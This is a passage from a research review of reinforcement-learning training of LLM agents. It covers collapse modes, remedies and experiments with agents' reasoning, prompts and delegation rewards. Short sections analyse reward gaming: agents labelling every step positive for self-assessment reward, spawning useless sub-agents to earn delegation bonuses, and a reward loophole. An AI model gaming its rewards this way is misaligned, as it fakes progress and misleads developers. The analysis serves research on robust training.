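In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) traced a different breakdown to the text an agent writes after reading tool output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, without a warm-up, to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code over several turns.

Output from a code interpreter can differ from the text the model saw in pretraining. Even with masking, the model has to continue from that output. In one rollout that Xue and colleagues examined, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn. Improbable stretches appeared in the second and third turns and became part of the input to later turns, and the fourth turn was nonsense.

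Improbable tokens can produce very large updates. For one token, the norm of the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is proportional to

|advantage| × ratio × √(1 − 2P + S)

Here P is the probability of the token the model wrote, S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, and the ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The square root is about 0.014 if the model wrote the likely token and about 100 times larger, 1.4, if it wrote the unlikely one.

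The importance ratio, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, can make this worse. Clipping caps the ratio for tokens from successful rollouts but not for tokens with a negative advantage. If other updates raise such a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the gradient is ten times as large.

An outcome reward also penalises a sensible first turn when the rollout goes wrong in its fourth. Xue and colleagues argue that this pushes the agent towards answering in a single turn to avoid errors in later ones. A comparison run limited to one turn trained smoothly, which supports the view that repeated tool feedback caused the breakdown.

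Their remedy is to exclude from the update any rollout that contains a void turn, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Void turns typically involve half-finished code, repeated text or replies that end too soon. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, using the best score within 1,000 updates for the unstable runs.

| Treatment of suspect text | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
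|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore the tokens with the largest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn, but train on the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Leave out rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Removing the tokens with the largest expected gradients helped little, so large gradients may not be the whole explanation. But the threshold for these filters is hard to tune, and a better one might have worked. The fourth row is more informative because it differs from the last row mainly in whether training still penalises the turns before the void one. The large gap between the two rows suggests that misplaced penalties caused much of the breakdown.

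### Correct rollouts that become less likely

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, examined the GRPO collapses that Jin and colleagues had seen in *Search-R1*. They trained search agents from four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 3 and 7 billion parameters. With ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps.

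Deng and colleagues measured the likelihood that the policy assigns to the agent's own text in correct rollouts. Training should raise it, since these rollouts have positive advantages. In a run on factual questions, this likelihood stayed flat at first while rewards rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly, while rewards kept rising and the gradient stayed stable. It then dropped sharply and the gradient exploded. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement.

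They also isolated the effect of single updates by resetting the model to the same checkpoint for each of a small set of questions, applying one GRPO update and measuring the change in the likelihood of that question's correct rollouts. With checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the likelihood fell on more than half the questions.

Part of the explanation is that correct and wrong rollouts often begin the same way. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong rollouts started with a search that found the same documents as a correct rollout. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, a query that starts every rollout in the group gets no net credit, even though every correct answer depends on it.

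Zero credit alone would not make the query less likely, but Deng and colleagues prove that wrong rollouts can lower the likelihood of correct ones under two conditions. The model must assign the wrong rollouts low probability, which enlarges their share of the update, and must represent them similarly to the correct ones, so that a change aimed at one also affects the other. Each fall in likelihood makes more text improbable, which causes further falls. Tool output also contributes, since the model's replies became less probable with each additional round of searching.

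Near the end of the run, entropy rose sharply and the agent wrote random tokens, but its response length and rate of valid searches hardly changed. A developer who tracked only the number of searches would have missed the collapse.

To prevent collapse, Deng and colleagues add a penalty when an update makes an action less likely even though the rollout's advantage is zero or positive. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, training collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, training stayed stable through at least step 500. The model's average accuracy on seven question sets was 44.1% with the penalty, compared with 33.6% for the best *Search-R1* checkpoint from before the collapse. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 48.0% and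 35.0%.

This is good evidence that falling likelihoods contribute to the collapse, but not that they start it. The penalty also limits how far the policy moves overall, as a KL penalty does, and these runs used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. A comparison with a stronger KL penalty would show whether protecting the correct rollouts specifically matters.

Stable training did not guarantee good tool use either. The 3-billion-parameter base model tended to search only once per question. Deng and colleagues then weakened the protection for the final answer's tokens to discourage early answers, and the model's average score rose from 36.0% to 44.0%.

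### Broken markers and a surviving skill

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* examines how two small models lost the tool-call format when trained on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a test in which an agent must call several tools over a conversation. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fragments of the markers that open and close a tool call began to appear in ordinary replies. Later, most outputs consisted of an opening tool marker followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker.

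The researchers found this by sorting outputs from successive stages of training into healthy calls, healthy replies, polluted text and collapsed text. Their counts show the order of events, but not why training favoured those markers.

A second test, ACEBench, provides the evidence that the skill survived. ACEBench has its own format for tool calls, and in that format the collapsed model scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. When the same test used the model's usual format, the collapsed model scored zero and the untrained one 31.6%. The surviving skill was mostly the ability to make simple calls, because both models scored zero on the multi-turn questions in ACEBench's format.

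The main results on BFCL-V3 show how different kinds of supervision affected the failure:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitation only | 16.75% | 20.0% |
| GRPO only | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0.0% |
| GRPO alternating with imitation of correct solutions | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| As above, with written reflections | 25.75% | 19.5% |

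The alternating method trains the model to imitate reference solutions to questions on which every rollout failed, then returns to GRPO. The last method also trains the model on written analyses of the strengths and mistakes in its rollouts. A warm-up before GRPO protected only one of the two models, while returning to imitation throughout training protected both. Mixing correct solutions into the groups of rollouts did not help, and neither did giving hints during sampling.

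Besides protecting the format, the alternating methods supply correct solutions where GRPO has no learning signal, so some of the gain probably comes from those solutions. The methods also make the model more dependent on the format used in training. In ACEBench's own format, the Qwen2.5 models trained with these two methods scored 8.75% and 12.0%, well below the untrained model, and the one trained only by imitation scored zero.

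### When penalties fall on tool use

An agent can also lose the ability to write working calls while calling its tools as often as before. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes this in Qwen2.5-3B, trained with multi-turn GRPO to solve mathematics problems with Python. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference without tools. The rate of tool use stayed roughly constant, but a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully, and incorrect rollouts came to contain more calls than correct rollouts did.

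The researchers prove that the total advantage on tool-call tokens is negative whenever wrong rollouts contain more such tokens per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most rollouts are correct. Suppose six rollouts are correct and take two turns each, while two are wrong and take six turns each, so each group has 12 turns in total. This version of GRPO counts a rollout's reward once for every turn, so the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for correct rollouts and −1 for wrong ones. If correct rollouts contain 40 tool-call tokens per turn and wrong ones contain 60, the total is 12 × 40 − 12 × 60 = −240.

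Long rollouts strengthen the effect, because averaging over all tokens gives them more weight. In 73.6% of the batches, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. Retries make rollouts even longer. After a call failed, the model was more likely to call a tool again on its next turn. Retries were also more common in wrong rollouts on all four models examined. A successful repair is therefore penalized if the agent later makes another mistake.

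A negative total does not necessarily damage tool use. The agent could still improve if training made bad calls less likely and good ones more likely, even if the penalties outweighed the rewards. The agent in the run described above also kept using its tools, whereas one might expect it to abandon them if training only discouraged calls. The analysis shows that GRPO can penalise useful calls, but the evidence that this caused the decline comes mainly from the effect of the remedy.

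That remedy, transition-aware credit assignment, has three parts. First, if the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, the method adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the average up to zero. In the example, the average is −240 ÷ 1,200 = −0.2, so adding 0.2 makes the advantages +1.2 in correct rollouts and −0.8 in wrong ones. Second, the method compares the average rewards of tool-using and direct rollouts. Third, it trains the model to imitate calls from earlier correct rollouts.

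Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 39.9% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 42.6% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 13.6% to 15.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B without the correction for negative credit lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, which supports the diagnosis. But removing either of the other parts lowered it by about as much, so negative credit was at most one of several problems.

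### Different failures or stages of one

The diagnoses differ in what changes early and in how the run ends:

| Diagnosis | Early change | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Trap | Rollouts vary less, and the spread of rewards often falls | Gradient spikes, sometimes with rising entropy |
| Void turns | Improbable tokens follow tool output | Gradient spikes, nonsense or a retreat to one turn |
| Likelihood displacement | Correct rollouts do not become more likely as reward rises | Entropy and gradient explode, and the text becomes random |
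| Control-token confusion | Stray markers appear in ordinary replies | Output shrinks to an opening marker and a stop |
| Negative tool credit | Fewer calls run successfully | Accuracy falls while tool use continues |

Void turns and likelihood displacement probably overlap. Both involve improbable text after tool output, penalties on good early turns and an exploding gradient. Deng and colleagues may have described how void turns become common in a run.

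The Echo Trap is harder to fit into the same sequence. A policy might first narrow to a template and then break into random text once the gradient spikes, which would explain why entropy falls in some accounts and rises sharply in others. But in the search agents of Deng and colleagues, entropy rose slowly from early in training, with no sign of narrowing first. Control-token confusion ends in the opposite state, with the model writing almost the same few tokens every time. There are probably at least two routes to collapse, then. Another pattern, the template collapse in *RAGEN-2* (2026), doesn't show up in entropy at all.

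*T2PO* (2026) instead attributes unstable multi-turn training to too little exploration. Narrow exploration could lead to a template but would not by itself explain why correct rollouts lose probability while rewards are still rising.

To test directly whether void turns and falling likelihood are the same failure, researchers could save a checkpoint shortly before a collapse and continue training several copies from it, each with a different remedy. They would record all the signals in every copy, including entropy within each rollout and variety across rollouts, since these can move in opposite directions. The failures would be the same if leaving out void turns also stopped the fall in likelihood and protecting likelihood also prevented void turns, but separate if each remedy removed only its own symptoms.

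The reward also needs checking when training looks unstable. Sun and Kazakov's knowledge-graph agent collapsed suddenly, and closing a loophole in its reward prevented the early collapse.

### Why PPO often lasts longer

Jin and colleagues found PPO more stable than GRPO for training search agents, and Wang and colleagues found the same on Bandit and Sokoban, where PPO collapsed later and reached higher scores. They attribute this to PPO's critic, which gives smoother estimates of how well a rollout is going.

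The diagnoses above suggest a more specific reason for PPO's stability. GRPO gives every token in a failed rollout the same negative advantage, including the long, improbable text after the agent has gone wrong. In PPO, a good critic already predicts failure by that point, so the remaining tokens get an advantage near zero and have less influence on the update. Deng and colleagues point out that earlier explanations based on improbable text do not account for PPO's stability. The critic may explain it, but testing this would require measuring how much of the gradient comes from such text under each method.

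PPO's advantage depends on the quality of the critic. On Frozen Lake, where random slips make success hard to predict, GRPO was more stable.

Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C3*, give a stronger counterexample. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WebShop and tested it repeatedly on 500 shopping tasks. With PPO and a penalty for invalid actions and repeated queries, success fell from 69.0% to 11.2%. With GDPO, a relative of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately, it fell less, from 68.8% to 40.2%.

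The two agents also failed in different ways. The GDPO agent ended its rollouts before buying anything. The PPO agent's final block of reasoning grew until it used up the space for text:

| PPO agent | Step 259 | Step 319 | Step 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 69.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% |
| Replies cut off at the length limit | 0.2% | 66.6% | 86.2% |
| Typical length of the last reasoning block, in characters | 328 | 7,962 | 8,432 |
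| Completed turns per rollout | 18.9 | 11.2 | 7.7 |

Searches and invalid actions remained fairly stable, so the penalty targeted behaviour that had little to do with this collapse. The penalty may even have contributed to the collapse, but the comparison doesn't show how PPO would have performed with the outcome reward alone.

A critic can also assign credit badly. In another PPO run, Jian and colleagues found that 29% of the 63,511 tokens they examined in turns with an invalid action or a repeated query had a positive advantage. Their remedy reverses those positive advantages and leaves the reward unchanged. With it, success on WebShop fell only from 66.2% to 60.8% under PPO and from 71.4% to 70.0% under GDPO.

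### Signs that come early enough

Gradient spikes usually appear too late to be a useful warning, since Wang and colleagues found that runs were unlikely to recover after them. In the run that Deng and colleagues tracked, the likelihood of correct rollouts began to fall about 60 steps before the gradient exploded. Recording this likelihood takes little extra computation because the training software already computes the probabilities.

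Averages over a whole batch can hide the problem. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) recommends measuring text that follows tool output separately from other text. The developers compare each token's probability under the current policy with that under a reference model, and watch the most extreme 5% of the differences. In a small reproduction, these differences grew steadily after tool calls, while the average loss, reward and entropy stayed stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. Microsoft does not claim a precise threshold, and says the experiment was too small for strong statistical conclusions.

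Some useful signs require no access to probabilities. Stray markers appear in ordinary replies before the agent loses the call format completely, and the share of calls that run successfully can fall while the number of calls stays the same. A sharp rise in replies that hit the length limit would have revealed the problem in the WebShop agent if its developers had checked more often than every 60 steps.

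*Long-MDR* (2026) acts on such a signal automatically. It trains research agents whose rollouts can last more than 75 turns, so one overconfident early decision can determine which sources an agent sees. When entropy collapses, the software returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The bonus starts out weaker because early training already includes plenty of exploration, and more pressure to explore could keep the agent from building on its first successes.

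This rule suits a policy that has become too narrow. When entropy is rising, as in the runs of Deng and colleagues, the trigger might never fire, and a stronger entropy bonus could make the problem worse. Developers therefore need to identify the type of failure before choosing a response. They also need to know how often a warning appears in runs that go on to succeed, and they can't learn that from studies of failed runs.

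### Remedies outside their original experiments

Most of these remedies have worked mainly in experiments by their designers. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* tested one of them, *SimpleTIR*'s filter for void turns, as a baseline. It averaged 27.5% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 39.7% on the 3-billion-parameter one, slightly below ordinary multi-turn GRPO. This doesn't contradict its large benefit in the original experiments, which started from base models prone to exploding gradients. The later comparison used instruction-tuned models, in which void turns may have been less of a problem.

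Findings about the update rule conflict too. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods, mainly on a 4-billion-parameter model, after making its training as stable as possible. Methods that let tokens with extreme ratios keep influencing the update collapsed, which fits the account of exploding gradients. GSPO, which clips according to the average ratio of a whole response, was stable. In the search experiments of Deng and colleagues, however, GSPO collapsed and averaged 33.1%, compared with 45.1% when they added their likelihood penalty.

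The KL penalty is also hard to judge. Adding it in *ARLArena* raised success on household tasks by 18.1 percentage points, while removing it in *RAGEN* improved success and kept training stable for longer. The *ARLArena* model had already learned from its own successful rollouts, so it had useful behaviour for the penalty to preserve. The much smaller model in *RAGEN* may have had to move further from its starting point to learn the games.

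Model size also limits these conclusions. Xue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with their filter, and it scored 59.9% on AIME 2024, but they compared remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model. The other diagnoses come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, usually with few repeated training runs. In *C3*, for example, the margins of error for the search results come from sampling answers four times from each trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

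## Experiments on the agent's own prompts, plans and instructions

An outcome reward favours useful plans and instructions only if they lead to success more often than useless ones. Several research groups have measured what happens to these plans and instructions during training, and some have tried to reward them more directly.

### Reasoning that fades

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues told agents to write their reasoning before each action, and deducted 0.1 from the reward when a reply lacked the required structure. The reasoning still got shorter during training. On the betting game Bandit, it shrank from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps. In a version where the payoffs contradicted what the options' names suggested, it shrank less, from 69 tokens to 31, perhaps because the agent had more to work out.

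Shorter reasoning can simply be more efficient, so Wang and colleagues also trained agents that acted without reasoning. The table gives success rates on 256 test tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit with new option names | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | Bandit with misleading names | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
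| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban puzzles | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with a new vocabulary | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Reasoning helped on Bandit, where a rollout is a single turn. After training on Sokoban, which takes several turns, the agents with and without reasoning differed by one or two tasks in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth favoured the agent that didn't reason.

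Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward for finishing a long task is the same whether the agent succeeded through sound reasoning or lucky trial and error. They found rollouts in which the agent described the game incorrectly and still earned a high reward. They conclude that agents need rewards that depend on the quality of their reasoning, but they did not train an agent with one. Their games also have few possible actions, so the agents may have stopped reasoning because they didn't need to.

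### Template collapse

An agent can also write varied reasoning that has little to do with its task. For example, a Sokoban agent might write in many different ways that it should push the box towards the target, without working out where the box is. *RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, calls this template collapse.

Developers who track entropy can miss it, because they usually measure how much the reasoning varies for a given prompt. Let X be everything the agent has read and written so far, and Z the reasoning it writes next. The total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

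H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

The conditional entropy, H(Z | X), is the variety that remains when X is fixed. The mutual information, I(X; Z), is how much the reasoning reveals about X.

Suppose an agent meets four puzzles (X) equally often and chooses among four equally likely texts (Z) for each. If every puzzle has its own four texts, there are 16 equally likely texts, so H(Z) is 4 bits. H(Z | X) is 2 bits, which leaves 2 bits of mutual information. If the agent uses the same four texts for every puzzle, H(Z) and H(Z | X) are both 2 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

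Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it with a matching test. They use the model in training to calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning in a batch after each of the batch's prompts. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, it should be most probable after the prompt that produced it. Under complete template collapse, the share of correct matches falls to chance, which is 1 in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts. A continuous version of the test takes the log-probability of the reasoning after its own prompt, subtracts the log of its average probability after all the prompts, and divides by its length.

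In runs without a remedy, mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is a better warning than entropy but only a moderately good predictor. Checking the format of replies did not help, because some runs with low mutual information had almost perfect formatting.

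### A weak signal and a constant pressure

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse in terms of signal and noise. One part of each update comes from the rewards, and another from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The researchers prove that the size of the reward part for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward part grew with the variance, while the other part stayed the same size.

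A prompt can therefore still change the policy when all its rollouts earn the same reward. The change comes from the penalty and the bonus, which act the same way whether or not the reasoning fits the prompt. According to the paper, many such updates erase the differences between the agent's reasoning on different prompts.

The proposed remedy is to train on the prompts with the most varied rewards. The software ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. For example, if eight prompts have variances of 6, 4 and six values of 0.1, it keeps only the first two. The filter in the original *RAGEN* kept a fixed share of the prompts, whereas this one keeps fewer when fewer are informative.

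The table shows the highest success rates without and with the filter. MetaMathQA is a set of math questions that the agent may retry. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
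| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

The gains are largest on Sokoban, and most of the losses are small. The filter also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in a separate Sokoban comparison, because the software computed updates for fewer prompts.

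Filtering can hurt when the prompts are about equally informative, because it discards useful data. The researchers recommend checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where the filter lowered success by 5 points. The filter also stopped helping when the researchers made Frozen Lake's outcomes mostly random, because the rewards then varied through luck.

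These results support the filter more than they support the explanation for template collapse. Varying the strength of the KL penalty and entropy bonus changed entropy more than mutual information and rarely led to reasoning that depended strongly on the prompt. If these terms were erasing the link between prompt and reasoning, weakening them should have restored it. The proof also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it fits Dr. GRPO best, yet the filter helped least with that method.

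Another experiment ranked prompts by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate agent on each. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the agents' success rates on Sokoban were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The last two agents would have learned little in any case, because their prompts had almost no variation in reward. The estimate of mutual information is more relevant, and it fell from 0.95 for the first agent to 0.73 for the last.

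One result counts against judging an agent's reasoning by mutual information alone. When the researchers kept every prompt but trained only on each prompt's best and worst rollouts, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. With the recommended filter, success was 23.6% and the estimate was 1.80.

### Reasoning that narrows the choice of action

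Reasoning that does fit the situation may still limit what an agent tries. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, trained agents on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. After imitation alone, agents did much better when they reasoned before acting. After GRPO, the agents that acted without reasoning did better:

| Model and training | ALFWorld, with reasoning | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with reasoning | WebShop, without |
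|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, imitation | 39.7% | 19.9% | 26.4% | 12.8% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 72.8% | 83.6% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| 7 billion, imitation | 63.8% | 46.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.1% | 72.9% |

With PPO, reasoning helped slightly in three of the four comparisons, so the pattern doesn't hold for every training method.

Zhang and Zhang measured the entropy of the action tokens alone, which make up a small part of each reply. This entropy was lower when the agent had reasoned first. The model often chooses an action in its reasoning, so the action tokens that follow are nearly certain. Zhang and Zhang call this exploration contraction.

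The measurement doesn't fully establish that the agent tried fewer actions. Suppose an agent decides in its reasoning to try the fridge half the time and the cupboard half the time, and always acts on that decision. Once the reasoning is written, the entropy of the action is zero, but the agent still tries both places equally often across rollouts. Zhang and Zhang argue that varied reasoning usually leads to the same action, and counting the distinct actions across rollouts would test this directly.

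The remedy has two stages. In the first, the agent chooses an action and then writes a justification, and the software samples more randomly when generating the tokens that determine the action. In the second, the agent goes back to reasoning before it chooses an action. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised success on ALFWorld from 73% to 83% for the smaller model and from 78% to 86% for the larger one. On WebShop, success rose from 57% to 64% for the smaller model and from 65% to 69% for the larger one. An entropy bonus on the whole output did better than ordinary GRPO but worse than the two-stage method.

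For the smaller model, success on ALFWorld was 73% without the first stage and 78% without the second. It was 81% without the extra randomness, so most of the gain came from changing the order. However, the two-stage agents did no better overall than the GRPO agents that never reasoned, and the larger one did about 4 points worse on WebShop. The main advantage of the two-stage method is that the agent still explains its choice before acting.

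### Training one model to write prompts for another

In these experiments, the reasoning and the actions belong to the same rollout and share one reward, so it is hard to tell whether the reasoning helped. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) separated the two in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* by training one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to write system prompts for a frozen second copy that carried out the tasks.

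The writer reads the current system prompt and a record of three or five attempts made with it, then writes an analysis of what went wrong, followed by a new prompt. During training, it produces eight candidate prompts, and the frozen agent replays the same three or five tasks with each. Each candidate's reward is the agent's average reward on those tasks, and GRPO compares the eight candidates. Because the tasks and the agent are the same for every candidate, differences in reward come from the prompts, apart from random variation in the agent's behaviour.

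When the same tasks are replayed, a prompt could earn reward by stating where an object is in a particular house. Shalev and colleagues therefore instructed the writer to produce prompts for future tasks, although the reward doesn't require this.

They also tested the writer on new types of task, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a good prompt. On ALFWorld, the training tasks were to place, examine, clean or heat an object, and the test tasks were to cool an object or place two. They trained another writer on MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games. Its training tasks were to cross a room, eat, wield a weapon and wear clothing, and its test tasks were to cross a dark room, read an item, put one on and zap a wand.

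Each test ran for ten rounds of attempts and rewriting. The table gives the success rate of the best prompt from each run, averaged over ten runs.

| Unseen task type | Initial prompt | Untrained writer, 3 attempts | Trained writer, 3 attempts | Untrained writer, 5 attempts | Trained writer, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| Place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
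| Dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| Read | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Put on | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The trained writer did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was zapping with three attempts, the hardest task, where the writer may have had too few successes to learn from. In one successful case, the writer identified cooling as something the agent could not do and instructed it to look for the fridge, although no training task had involved cooling.

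Some of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also chose each run's best prompt using the same tasks they used to report its success, which inflates both writers' scores relative to the initial prompt.

The training data came only from the first four of ten rounds, and the share of the best prompts that appeared in later rounds ranged from 32.5% to 55%. Shalev and colleagues see this as evidence that the writer kept improving its own prompts. But the later rounds made up six of the ten, so they would contain about 60% of the best prompts even if quality had stopped improving.

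Transfer to a different environment was less reliable. The MiniHack writer that read five attempts beat the untrained writer on four of the six ALFWorld task types. For example, it raised success at heating objects from 21.9% to 40.6%. The writer that read three attempts did worse than the untrained one on all six, and success at cleaning objects fell from 56.7% to 39.6%. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards during training. With only three tasks to replay, all eight candidate prompts are more likely to fail every task, and GRPO gets no learning signal when their rewards are equal.

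### Guidance that becomes its own reward

Developers can also base rewards on an agent's own judgement of its progress. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a brief assessment before each action, labelling its progress positive, neutral or negative. The agent then read the assessment when choosing what to do. Later in training, these labels also added +0.1, 0 or −0.1, respectively, to the reward for finishing the task.

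An agent could exploit this reward by labelling every step positive. An ALFWorld rollout can last 50 steps, so the agent could earn 5 points this way, while the paper gives 1 point as the typical reward for success. The researchers note that the reward is not potential-based and could lead the agent away from the real goal.

They therefore gave the labels no reward for the first 40 of 100 training steps, raised the reward's weight to its full value by step 50, held it there until step 70 and reduced it to zero by step 80. The table shows how the timing affected a 1.7-billion-parameter model on WebShop.

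| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 32.0% |
| Written guidance, no reward for labels | 49.2% |
| Guidance, with labels rewarded from the start | 39.7% |
| Guidance, with a delayed reward that did not fade | 53.2% |
| Guidance, with a delayed reward that faded to zero | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels from the start was worse than never rewarding them. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's early judgements, which were too poor to learn from. The agent may also have learned to give itself positive labels regardless of how well it did. Measuring the share of positive labels in failed rollouts would help distinguish the two explanations.

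Most of the improvement on WebShop came from having the agent write guidance at all, even though only the task outcome earned reward at that stage. In *RAGEN*, by contrast, the agents' reasoning faded. One possible reason for the difference is that the assessment was specifically meant to judge the latest step, while the *RAGEN* agents could write whatever they liked.

The full method also beat ordinary GRPO on ALFWorld, by 10 to 17 points across three models. Guidance copied from a larger model was less useful. The researchers first trained the small model to imitate assessments by a 32-billion-parameter model. Using the imitated assessments as a reward made training unstable, and using them only to guide actions brought no lasting gain. They suggest that these assessments did not suit the situations the agent reached as its behaviour changed.

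### Kimi's rewards for delegation

Some agents write instructions for sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the company Moonshot, describes Agent Swarm, a system in which a main agent divides a task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents that work at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Moonshot as reporting that the system can use up to 100 sub-agents. Training updated only the main agent.

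The developers wanted to prevent "serial collapse", in which the main agent does all the work itself. An agent that delegates badly at first may never get enough practice to benefit from delegating, as with the abandoned tool in the earlier theoretical example.

Kimi's description of the reward adds two terms to the one for completing the task:

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish reward

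The parallel reward encourages the main agent to create sub-agents. On its own, it would also encourage spurious parallelism, in which the agent creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The finish reward therefore depends on sub-agents completing their assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end of training only the task result is rewarded.

The finish reward discourages assignments that sub-agents can't complete, but not pointless ones. A main agent could ask ten sub-agents to look up the same easy fact and earn both added rewards. Only the task result would discourage this, and only if the extra work led to worse answers or used up resources the agent needed. Fading the weights of the added rewards removes the incentive to create useless sub-agents, but an agent may keep creating them if this doesn't hurt the task result.

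The developers justify these rewards mainly by reasoning, since they published no ablations that remove one reward at a time or keep the weights constant. They also added a computational constraint to push the agent further towards parallel work, so we can't tell from the finished system's performance which measure mattered. Zhang adds that others could not reproduce the training from the published details of the optimiser and data.

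*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, measured how many sub-agents ran at once on average and how much time this saved over running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. This is consistent with some wasteful delegation by Kimi K2.5, but it could also reflect uneven assignments, where the main agent has to wait for the slowest sub-agent.

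### Delegation without a delegation bonus

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a research system that learns to delegate even though it is rewarded only for a correct final answer, not for creating sub-agents or finishing faster. The main agent and its sub-agents are the same model with different instructions, and training updates it in both roles.

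A sub-agent may send back a false claim that the main agent ignores before reaching a correct answer, or it may find the right evidence in a rollout that still fails. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore use a separate model to label each sub-agent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report never receives a negative advantage from the rollout, and a harmful report never receives a positive one. Neutral reports keep the rollout's advantage.

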